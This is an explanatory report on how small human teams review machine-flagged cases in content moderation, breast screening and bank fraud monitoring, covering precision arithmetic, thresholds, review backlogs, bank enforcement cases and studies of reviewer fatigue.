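# High-volume human review of algorithmic decisions: evidence from content moderation, medical screening and fraud detection, and how military targeting differs

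## How small teams review large numbers of machine-flagged cases

Social media companies, cancer screening programmes and banks all have to check more cases than their staff could look at, and many of them use software to pick out the few that people review. The software gives each case a score, which estimates how likely it is to be of the kind sought, such as a post that breaks the rules or a payment made by a thief. When the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the case (banks usually call the flag an "alert"), and a member of a review team looks at it and decides what to do.

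The volume of cases explains the use of software, but the reasons for keeping human reviewers are more mixed. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, collects the reasons that legal scholars and human rights bodies give for keeping them in content moderation. Some concern accuracy, since software handles context and linguistic nuance poorly and performs worse on material unlike what it was trained on. Others are that someone should be able to stop a failing system, explain a decision intelligibly and answer for it, and these would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than people. Legal scholars disagree about accountability. Griffin and Stallman, whom Vargas Penagos cites, think that platforms in the EU do not need a human reviewer for that purpose because the law already regulates the company's liability. Studies of error rates are relevant mainly to the reasons about accuracy.

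### Three cases

In May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a politician's speech to parliament. The speaker said that public officials, including himself, should hang, and compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to hold back the Nile. Meta's software flagged the post 45 times between June and September, according to *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), a decision by the Oversight Board, the outside panel that rules on disputed moderation at Meta. Reviewers looked at two of the flags. One reviewer found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rule against incitement to violence.

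Meta would probably have removed a post from an ordinary account at that point. But this outlet was in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain accounts an extra level of review, so the video stayed up pending that review. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that the video broke no rule, because a news outlet was informing the public about a speech and the threat in the speech was rhetorical. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed in April 2024.

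An ordinary reviewer works with less than those experts had. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, last updated in November 2024, each reviewer goes through a queue of posts one at a time, sometimes with added context such as the comments beneath a post. Meta says the review tool highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and defines difficult terms in pop-up notes. The reviewer can leave the post up, take it down or pass it to specialists. In *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice-president of operations, wrote that two people reviewing the same posts would in theory always make the same decisions. The Pakistani video was ten minutes long, and Meta told the Board that it is hard to separate credible threats from heated rhetoric when reviewing at scale. One split decision doesn't show how often reviewers disagree, but in this case only people with more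 time and more knowledge of the country reached the right answer.

In the English breast screening programme, two specialists separately examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) described the process in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* when planning a trial of reading order. The specialists are radiologists, advanced radiographers or breast clinicians. They read in batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break, at an average of two women a minute, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If the two disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates.

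Only the further tests establish whether a recalled woman has cancer. A woman with a clear result hears nothing more until her next invitation, and if the readers missed a tumour, she may find it herself before then. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier images, and others began to grow afterwards. In the 2014 routine, readers rather than software flag the cases, and the further tests serve as the review, which makes breast screening a useful comparison for systems in which a machine does the first sorting.

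Banks publish much less about their teams. When software flags a payment, an analyst would typically look at the amount, the recipient and the customer's past behaviour, often alongside the software's score, and then release the payment, block it or ring the customer. If the analyst suspects a crime, a US bank must generally also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

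*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024, most of them from the fraud detection company Feedzai) simulates how a bank might divide fraud alerts between one model and nine analysts, each of whom can take only a limited number of cases. The model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud. Another model, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly. An optimiser then assigns all the alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors within everyone's limit. Without the limits, each alert would go to whichever of the model and the analysts was most likely to judge it correctly, so an analyst who consistently outperformed the model and the other analysts would receive every case.

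The method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives, but it was tested on simulated analysts. Alves and colleagues generated the analysts' decisions because no sizeable public dataset records several people judging the same cases, and they made the errors depend on the features of each alert. A real bank's gain would depend on whether its analysts' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

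### The sequence they share

The three routes have the same steps in roughly the same order: scoring, flagging, a queue, review, action, audit and appeal. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes most of them for one platform. Software checks each video on upload, using signals such as keywords, images and audio. If it finds nothing, the video goes live. If it finds a possible violation, it sends the video to a moderator, or removes it at once when its confidence is high. The creator receives a notice with the reason and can appeal, and moderators decide the appeal.

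TikTok has two thresholds, one for flagging a video and a higher one for removing it without human review. In the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them by software alone, according to Social Media Today. People were involved in the other 6 million or so. Meta is also moving towards automated review. In June 2026 it said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In routine breast screening in England, by contrast, two people look at every case.

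Teams also differ in the order in which they review cases. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. English mammogram readers take the women in the order of their appointments. Ranking should bring the most important cases to reviewers first, but a case near the bottom may wait indefinitely. The Oversight Board found an example in HIPO, a system Meta uses to find its own wrongful removals. Meta had mistakenly removed a post reporting on a terrorist organisation. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers were working on HIPO at the time, the post did not rank as high priority, and nobody looked at it again until the Board took up the case.

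HIPO is one form of audit. In 2018 Facebook also checked a sample of its reviewers' decisions every week and audited the people who did the checking, according to Silver. Breast screening programmes count their interval cancers, which they find through patients' later medical records. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to publish error rates for their automated moderation and requires the largest ones to undergo an audit every year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Audits protect the software as well as the people whose cases are reviewed. Meta and TikTok both use reviewers' decisions to train their systems, so if reviewers make the same mistake often enough, the software can learn to flag cases on the basis of it.

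Appeal is the last step. The same EU law entitles users to a statement of reasons and lets them challenge a decision within the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed 30% of them. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% is a poor guide to the error rate across all decisions. Users can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which takes disputes over six platforms, including complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

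People can appeal a decision only if they know a mistake may have happened. A creator whose video disappears knows this, but a woman with an overlooked tumour does not, nor does a bank customer who is the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR).

### Base rate, sensitivity, specificity and precision

Four numbers describe the cases and how well any such system sorts them. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true, meaning of the kind sought. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true.

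Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases a month, of which 5,000 are true, a base rate of 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 90%, it catches 4,500 of the true cases and misses 500. With a specificity of 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the 995,000 harmless cases, which is 19,900.

| | True cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
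| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers therefore receive 24,400 flags, of which 4,500 are true, a precision of 18%. The machine classifies 98% of all cases correctly, but that figure means little because true cases are so rare that a machine that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time.

Precision is low here mainly because of the base rate. There are 199 harmless cases for every true one, so the machine's 2% error rate on harmless cases produces more false flags than true ones. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, precision equals *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). At a base rate of 5%, the same machine would have a precision of 70%. At the original base rate, raising its specificity from 98% to 99% would raise precision only to 31%.

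The example is close to real figures. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That share is only a proxy for the base rate, because it includes wrongful removals (TikTok restored 8.4 million videos) and excludes violations the company missed.

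Breast screening allows a fuller calculation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used figures for England in which readers recalled 40 of every 1,000 women screened and 7.8 had cancer, a precision of just under 20%. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, came to about 3 per 1,000, against a target of 2.3. Counting all of them as misses gives a sensitivity of about 72% and a specificity of about 97%. The true sensitivity must be somewhat higher, since some of those cancers did not exist on the day of the screening. Few other fields could make even this rough calculation, because it requires following up the cases that were cleared.

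### What the two errors cost

A system can act on a harmless case or miss a real one. On a social platform, the first error removes harmless speech, such as the report of a parliamentary debate before an election in the Pakistani example. The platform can restore the post, but the news may be old by then. A missed threat or scam stays visible to however many people it attracts.

In screening, a needless recall means further tests and an anxious wait, while a missed cancer delays treatment and may lead to death, so medicine generally treats the false alarm as the lesser harm. But screening also finds cancers that would never have caused the patient any trouble, and treating them does harm even though they are recorded as true cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore wanted any rise in detection to come with a matching fall in interval cancers.

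Banks can measure much of the cost of a mistake in money. Blocking a legitimate payment irritates the customer, and missing a fraud costs roughly the sum stolen, so the cost varies by payment.

The relative harm of misses and needless actions determines how strong a suspicion should be before anyone acts on it. If a miss does *k* times as much harm as a needless action, and a case has probability *p* of being true, then leaving it alone has an expected harm of *kp* and acting on it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Acting therefore does less expected harm when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 20% if a miss is four times as bad and 2% if it is 49 times as bad. In the worked example, the 500 misses outweigh the 19,900 false flags once *k* passes about 40, if someone acts on every flag. There is no agreed value of *k* for speech.

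Human review lets an organisation set a lower threshold and miss fewer true cases, because a false flag that a reviewer catches takes some working time instead of leading to a deleted post or a blocked payment. This benefit depends entirely on reviewers catching the false flags. In the example, there are 19,900 of these a month, mixed in with 4,500 real ones.

Armed forces now also use software to nominate people and buildings for attack, with an officer or a small team approving or rejecting each nomination. Nobody can undo a strike, the people it kills cannot appeal, and the attacker may never learn whether the software identified the target correctly. These differences raise the question of how much of the civilian evidence on review still holds here.

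## How many cases reach a reviewer: thresholds, caps and backlogs

The reviewers in the worked example receive 24,400 flags a month. If there are ten of them, each with 120 hours a month for reviewing after leave, training and meetings, and a careful look at one case takes ten minutes, they can review 7,200 cases a month, about 30% of what arrives.

Managers set the threshold, which determines how many cases arrive, and the staff budget, which determines how many hours the team has to review them. If there are more cases than the team can fully review in those hours, it must either spend less time on each case or leave some unread.

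### Four ways to close the gap

Reviewing every flag for ten minutes takes 4,067 hours a month, which means 34 reviewers instead of ten. The price is 24 more salaries.

Ten reviewers could also get through all 24,400 flags by spending just under three minutes on each. This would save the salaries of extra reviewers but lead to more mistakes. If hurried reviewers wrongly cleared one true case in ten, they would let through 450 a month, nearly as many as the 500 that the software misses. They would also have less time to recognise the 19,900 false flags.

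A higher threshold sends the team fewer cases. Suppose that raising it until the software flags exactly 7,200 cases lowers sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Reviewers then get 3,000 true cases and 4,200 harmless ones. Precision rises from 18% to 42%, so the software looks better to its users, but it now misses 2,000 true cases a month instead of 500.

Raising the threshold removed 17,200 cases from the queue, 1,500 of them true. Finding those 1,500 would take 2,867 hours of review, or nearly two hours each, compared with 24 minutes for each true case above the higher threshold. Whether that is too long depends on how harmful a missed case is. A team can learn how long it takes to find a true case below its threshold only by reviewing some of the cases that score there.

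The 60% is an assumption, but with any score that sorts cases reasonably well, the yield will fall as the threshold comes down. In their fraud simulation, Alves and colleagues set the software to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate bank account applications. The share of alerts that were really fraud was about 11% at the 5% setting and about 6% at the 15% setting.

The last choice is to change nothing and let the backlog grow by 17,200 cases a month. After a year 206,400 cases would be waiting, which is more than two years' work even if the software stopped flagging new ones. Reviewers who took cases in order of arrival would see about 1,330 true cases a month. If they took the highest scores first they would see 3,000, but they would never reach the lower-scored cases, so the effect would be the same as raising the threshold.

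| Choice | Cases reviewed a month | True cases that reach a reviewer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 reviewers, ten minutes a case | 24,400 | 4,500 | 24 more salaries |
| Ten reviewers, just under three minutes a case | 24,400 | 4,500 | More mistakes in review |
| Ten reviewers, higher threshold | 7,200 | 3,000 | 1,500 more misses by the software |
| Ten reviewers, backlog in order of arrival | 7,200 | About 1,330 | Long waits, and most cases never reviewed |

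Some teams have legal deadlines. A US bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after first detecting the facts that may call for one, so a long enough backlog breaks the law whatever the unread cases contain.

### Why queues lengthen before a team is full

Thirty-four reviewers would be enough only if nothing went wrong, because they would have to be busy 99.7% of the time. If one were off sick for a month, the team would fall 640 cases behind.

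Even without absences, a team this busy has queues, because cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. Time that a reviewer spends idle on a quiet morning does not come back in the afternoon when 50 cases arrive at once. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer who takes cases in order, when arrivals are random and review times vary widely:

mean time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

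Service time is the average length of a review, and utilisation, *u*, is the share of working time that the incoming cases fill. The average number of cases waiting or under review is *u*/(1 − *u*), and cases arrive at a rate of *u* divided by the service time. Dividing the number of cases by the arrival rate gives the average time each case spends waiting and under review, which is the service time divided by (1 − *u*).

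If each review takes ten minutes, a case takes 20 minutes from arrival to decision at 50% utilisation. At 90% it takes 100 minutes, 90 of them spent waiting, and at 99% it takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 working hours. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

Cases wait much less when a team shares one queue than when a lone reviewer is equally busy, because whoever is free takes the next case. At 99.7% utilisation, the average wait would settle at around an hour and a half for 34 reviewers and about 50 hours for one. But the wait still rises steeply as utilisation nears 100%. Keeping utilisation at 90% in the example would take 38 reviewers, and a manager looking at the budget might well see the last four as idle.

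### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, chose the higher threshold. Later inquiries recorded much of its reasoning in two documents, the statement of facts that its parent company agreed on with the Justice Department in 2018 and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports and can fine banks for failing to file them.

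From 2004 the bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, the "Security Blanket", scored transactions each month for how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, regardless of the scores. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it had grown. In its memos, it usually justified this by saying that investigators' time was better spent on the other tool, a set of 22 rules called Queries, which were more likely to find something suspicious. But the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

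For several Queries on wire transfers, staff used a "triage" process to decide which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. These Queries also could not generate a new alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

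For much of the period the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32 according to the statement of facts and 30 according to FinCEN. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in an internal document that the alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work wrote to the chief compliance officer that the bank would file 47% more SARs that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more law enforcement inquiries, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and wrote again in April 2010. Some months later the bank hired two investigators.

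The same memo contained evidence that the caps were missing suspicious activity. Every month staff reviewed a small sample of cases that had scored just too low to be flagged, which is called below-threshold testing. By October 2009 they had tested 47 cases, and 17 of them (36%, misstated in the memo as 26%) had led to a SAR. In the year to November 2011, the rate was between 30% and 80% on the four Queries that the bank tested this way, and FinCEN put the average at 50%.

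A SAR records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so these rates are not quite precision. Even so, they are very high for cases the software had set aside. In the worked example, about one in eleven of the cases below the higher threshold was true, whereas an investigator at U.S. Bank could expect to file a SAR on about half the cases opened from just below the threshold. Committee members who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had no one to read the extra alerts.

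In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed in the ordinary way. The employee who came up with this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold. According to the statement of facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with.

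A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610. The bank now used thresholds, as its regulator expected, but still set them according to the size of the team. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

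Staff knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), objected to limiting alerts according to the number of staff available to review them. The chief compliance officer deleted the references to caps from a presentation for the chief executive. FinCEN later fined a former risk officer of the bank.

After an OCC order in 2015, the bank re-examined selected periods, mostly of six months, without the old limits. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering $719 million in transactions. Of those SARs, 1,528 came from alerts that the bank had suppressed, and most of the others concerned customers or money transfers that it had monitored badly. About 9% of the new alerts led to a SAR, far below the rate in the earlier tests. That fits the falling yield described above, since the tests had sampled only the cases closest to the cutoff, though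 the look-back also covered other kinds of transaction. In about 2014, between the tests and the look-back, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell outside the limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity on 26 of them (38%).

More investigators would not have solved everything, because an analyst could also lack the time or cooperation to settle an alert. In April 2011 the software flagged the account of Scott Tucker's brother. Tucker was running a huge illegal lending business through the bank. An analyst asked the local branch to explain several large withdrawals, and a branch employee replied that he was reluctant to contact such a valuable customer. With the 30-day deadline near and no proper answer, the analyst closed the alert without a report.

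The penalties came to $613 million in February 2018. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) lists a $453 million forfeiture to the Justice Department, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. The penalties covered the Tucker accounts and unmonitored money transfers as well as the alert caps. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on its controls and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

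### TD Bank and the cases since

FinCEN had warned the industry before 2018 that it considered it reckless to limit alerts according to staffing. The U.S. Bank penalty reinforced that warning, but its effect on other firms seems modest, judging by those that regulators have caught since.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of alerts at TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States. In 2016 the head of the bank's investigations unit reported that the unit was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting before hiring. By 2018 the backlog had grown to over 70,000 alerts, and investigators were handling fewer than 60% of alerts within the bank's own time limits. When a senior executive raised the problem in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering suggested looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

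TD cleared the alerts in 2020 with more staff, overtime and contractors, whose work some employees called shoddy. Reviewing more alerts also created more work at the next stage, because investigators found more customers whose accounts the bank wanted to close. Closure requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and until about that summer one person reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers awaiting closure received more than $5 billion into their accounts, and TD could keep moving a customer's money for months after identifying the customer as suspicious.

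The largest gap in monitoring produced no backlog because the software never screened the transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automatic monitoring (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024). Senior executives kept to what they called a "flat cost paradigm", meaning the budget was not to rise from year to year. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. A manager who looked only at the length of the review queue would have seen an improvement.

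In October 2024 two TD companies pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.89 billion in criminal penalties, and the bank agreed to a $1.3 billion FinCEN penalty. The OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed fines of $450 million and $123.5 million, which the other agencies credited against their own, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), so the total was a little over $3 billion. TD also agreed to cap the assets of its US banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account, which is the source of the backlog figures here. TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while the investigation was under way.

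Until late 2021, four employees at Canaccord Genuity, a New York stockbroking firm, were responsible for more than 100 different surveillance reports, many of them daily, alongside their other duties. Some reports went unread for up to four years. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) sets out these findings, which the firm admitted, for a period beginning in March 2018, two weeks after the U.S. Bank settlement. One report on low-priced shares could run to 50,000 lines a day. The employee in charge filtered it to show only trades of over a million shares that made up more than half of that day's market in the share, and conceded that this was to "manage" the workload. A colleague set the cut-offs for another report by trial and error in the first couple of weeks on the job.

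Over several years, many of these reports did not lead to a single referral, and neither of the managers responsible asked why. When examiners requested evidence of the reviews in late 2020, one employee falsified nearly 400 documents. A preliminary count found that the firm had failed to file at least 160 SARs. *FinCEN Imposes Record Penalty on Broker-Dealer* (Caballero, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that FinCEN set the penalty at $80 million, but the firm immediately paid the Treasury $35 million. FinCEN credited two $20 million fines from other regulators and suspended the remaining $5 million until the firm had completed a look-back.

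A larger penalty followed in August 2026, when UBS Financial Services agreed to pay $125 million. It had failed to make changes it promised in a 2018 settlement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026). More than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion, went unmonitored, according to the law firm Troutman. As at TD, the main fault was that the software never screened some transactions.

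Enforcement cases cannot show how common such shortcuts are, because firms that hired enough people don't appear in them. They do show that a firm can limit how many cases are reviewed without setting an explicit cap. Canaccord used a filter in a spreadsheet of trades, and TD left certain types of transactions unmonitored.

### Ranking and daily quotas in card fraud

Card companies openly cap the number of alerts they investigate. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system developed with the payments company Worldline. Every day it ranks transactions by their estimated chance of fraud and raises 100 alerts, a limit set by cost and the organisation of work. Investigators contact the cardholders to find out whether each payment was genuine. About 0.2% of transactions in the data were fraudulent,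 so 100 alerts picked at random would usually contain no fraud. The company therefore judges the system by the share of its 100 alerts that turn out to be fraud.

Under a quota, investigators review a set number of alerts, so the threshold for review shifts with the volume of fraud. They look at weak alerts on a quiet day and pass over strong ones during a wave of fraud. Under a fixed threshold, the workload varies instead, and a backlog builds when more alerts arrive than investigators can review.

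The same arrangement got U.S. Bank into trouble, partly because US banks must report any transaction of $5,000 or more that they have reason to suspect, with no exemption for lack of staff. Card fraud is also more likely to be noticed by its victims. A cardholder who finds a strange payment on a statement is likely to complain, so the company learns about much of what its quota left out. Nobody complains about successful money laundering, which is why the below-threshold tests that U.S. Bank abandoned were so valuable.

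Quotas also affect what the software learns. Investigators check only the cases that the model scored as risky, so a model trained on their findings can miss a new kind of fraud that it scores low. Carcillo and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to combine a model trained on older transactions whose status has become reasonably clear with one trained on the investigators' recent findings. The other is to use part of the quota for exploration, meaning cases chosen for what the model could learn from them instead of for their high scores. If ten of the 100 daily alerts go to exploration, investigators lose the ten lowest-scoring of their ordinary alerts. Choosing all 100 at random would teach the model a great deal, but it would miss more fraud in the meantime than any working fraud team could accept.

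### Assigning cases to people and models

Ranking determines which cases people review, and other methods determine who reviews each one. Flagged cases usually go to analysts at random. Alves and colleagues used nine simulated analysts to test an alternative, which sends each alert to the person or model likely to judge it best without exceeding anyone's caseload limit.

Those limits have to apply to short periods. An analyst who can take 600 cases a month cannot take 300 of them on a Monday, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into batches and sets a maximum for each person in each batch. FiFAR is a public dataset for testing such methods, with a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Some of the analysts are unfair to older applicants, and others rely heavily on the model's score. The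 tests can also remove a share of the analysts from each batch to simulate holidays and illness. On its own, the model in FiFAR catches 57.9% of the frauds when it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants.

Analyst absences also affect how the model should be trained. Some researchers train it together with the system that assigns cases and do not penalise it for mistakes on cases that will go to a person, so it specialises in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues argue against this for real teams, because when half the analysts are away, the model would have to decide the cases it is worst at. They train the model and the assignment system separately. Their method also needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is all that most banks would have.

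Both teams simulated their analysts because they lacked real data. In 2023 the FiFAR team knew of only two public datasets with enough identifiable human decisions to train a system for several reviewers. One has 4,374 chest X-rays read by 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled for hate speech by 170 online workers, about 87 tweets each, which is too few to show what kind of post a particular worker tends to get wrong. An assignment system would have to learn the typical errors of every member of a team, including the replacements for people who left.

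Better assignment does not add reviewer hours either. In the nine-analyst experiment, the model decided about a tenth of the alerts itself because the design gave it and each analyst roughly equal shares. The ten reviewers in the worked example can review 7,200 of their 24,400 flags at ten minutes each. For every flag to be decided within the month, the model would have to decide the other 17,200, about 70%, without human review.

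## Speed, rare findings and fatigue in a single review

A team that cannot hire more people and will not let the model decide alone has to review cases faster or for longer. In the worked example, two reviewers could get through almost all of the 24,400 monthly flags at 100 cases an hour, a pace some researchers assume for content moderators. It is much less certain how well anyone judges the 300th case of the day when most of the others were harmless.

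### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines began to miss more of them after about 30 minutes on watch, and those searching for aircraft after about 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection dropped after half an hour, and he recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for such work. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

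The idea has influenced working rules outside radar. English guidance on cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and EU rules limit how long airport staff may look at baggage X-rays without one. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 608 studies on the subject in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* and found only four that observed people doing their real jobs. One was the wartime radar report. In the second, 16 radar operators watched live air traffic mixed with simulated signals, and their detection did not decline. In the third, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour and could choose their own breaks found as many simulated weapons as colleagues on the usual 20-minute turns. The fourth, of Norwegian mammogram readers, found a small decline.

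Laboratory tests differ from this kind of work in several ways. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so a lapse of attention meant a miss, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Volunteers also work at a pace someone else sets, and they know that no patient will suffer if they overlook something.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

The 2024 study used data from the English trial of reading order described earlier. In half of the batches, the second reader read the cases in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This made no difference to the number of cancers they found. The software also recorded the time of every decision, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could follow each reader's performance from case to case.

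The researchers had records for 1,069,566 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. They counted any gap of 20 minutes or more between decisions as a break and measured readers' performance over the next 200 women. Readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman. The mean was 69 seconds because a few cases took far longer. The researchers also knew which women had developed symptoms of a missed cancer within three years, so they could count misses as well as detections. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 had a cancer that came to light later.

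As readers went on, they recalled fewer women but did not find significantly fewer cancers. Readers wanted to recall 4.66% of women just after a break, 3.69% by the 100th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. Over the same stretch, the mean time per woman fell from about 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the highest and lowest of these rates amounts to 28,400 women recalled unnecessarily. The real saving would be smaller, because a second reader and often an arbitrator also have a say before a woman is recalled.

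The recall rate fell just as much for readers who took the batch in reverse, so healthier women later in the batch do not explain it. The same fall appeared when the team compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it was not simply that quick, confident readers chose longer sessions. After a break of eight hours or more, readers started the day recalling about 5% of women, and a short break during the day only partly returned them to that rate.

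Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that programmes should let readers choose the length of their sessions and interrupt them as little as possible. They also warned against applying their result to tasks unlike mammography.

### Telling cases apart and readiness to say yes

A reviewer can make fewer false alarms either by getting better at telling true cases from harmless ones or by becoming more reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two changes by assuming that each case seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Harmless cases vary around a low average and true cases around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The reviewer's decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer says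 yes, and it is separate from the score at which the software flags a case.

Researchers estimate both from a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The decision threshold, c, is zero when the reviewer makes both kinds of error at the same rate, and it rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to say yes.

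The worked example, with 4,500 true flags and 19,900 false ones, shows why the distinction matters. The first row below describes a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold one standard deviation above the average for harmless cases. The second row raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, and the third keeps the first row's threshold but lowers d′ to 1.5.

| Reviewer | True cases confirmed | Harmless cases wrongly confirmed |
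|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,790 | 3,160 |
| More reluctant to say yes | 3,110 | 1,330 |
| Less able to tell cases apart | 3,110 | 3,160 |

The reluctant reviewer and the less able one miss the same number of true cases, but only the reluctant one spares 1,830 harmless cases in exchange. A manager who measured only misses could not tell them apart, even though they need different remedies.

As the English readers worked through a session, their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (d′) stayed about the same, but their threshold for recalling a woman (c) rose. They also seem to have ended their search of each image sooner. A higher threshold should make readers miss some cancers, unless almost all the women they no longer recall are healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this was roughly true in England, where readers start from a generous recall policy and the first women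 they stop recalling have only minimal signs of disease.

### Why the Norwegian readers may have done worse

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus meeting. Their estimate of a radiologist's sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the 10th case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th. Over the same range, false positives fell from 5.4% of readings to 4.3%, and the median reading time fell from 35 seconds to 23.

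Late in the batch, radiologists flagged about 1,100 fewer false positives and 30 fewer cancers per 100,000 readings. The number of cancers that one radiologist missed and the other caught rose by only about six, and that rise was not statistically significant. If radiologists had merely begun to overlook cancers that their colleagues still saw, that number would have risen by about 30. Either both radiologists missed the other 24 or so, or there were fewer cancers to find.

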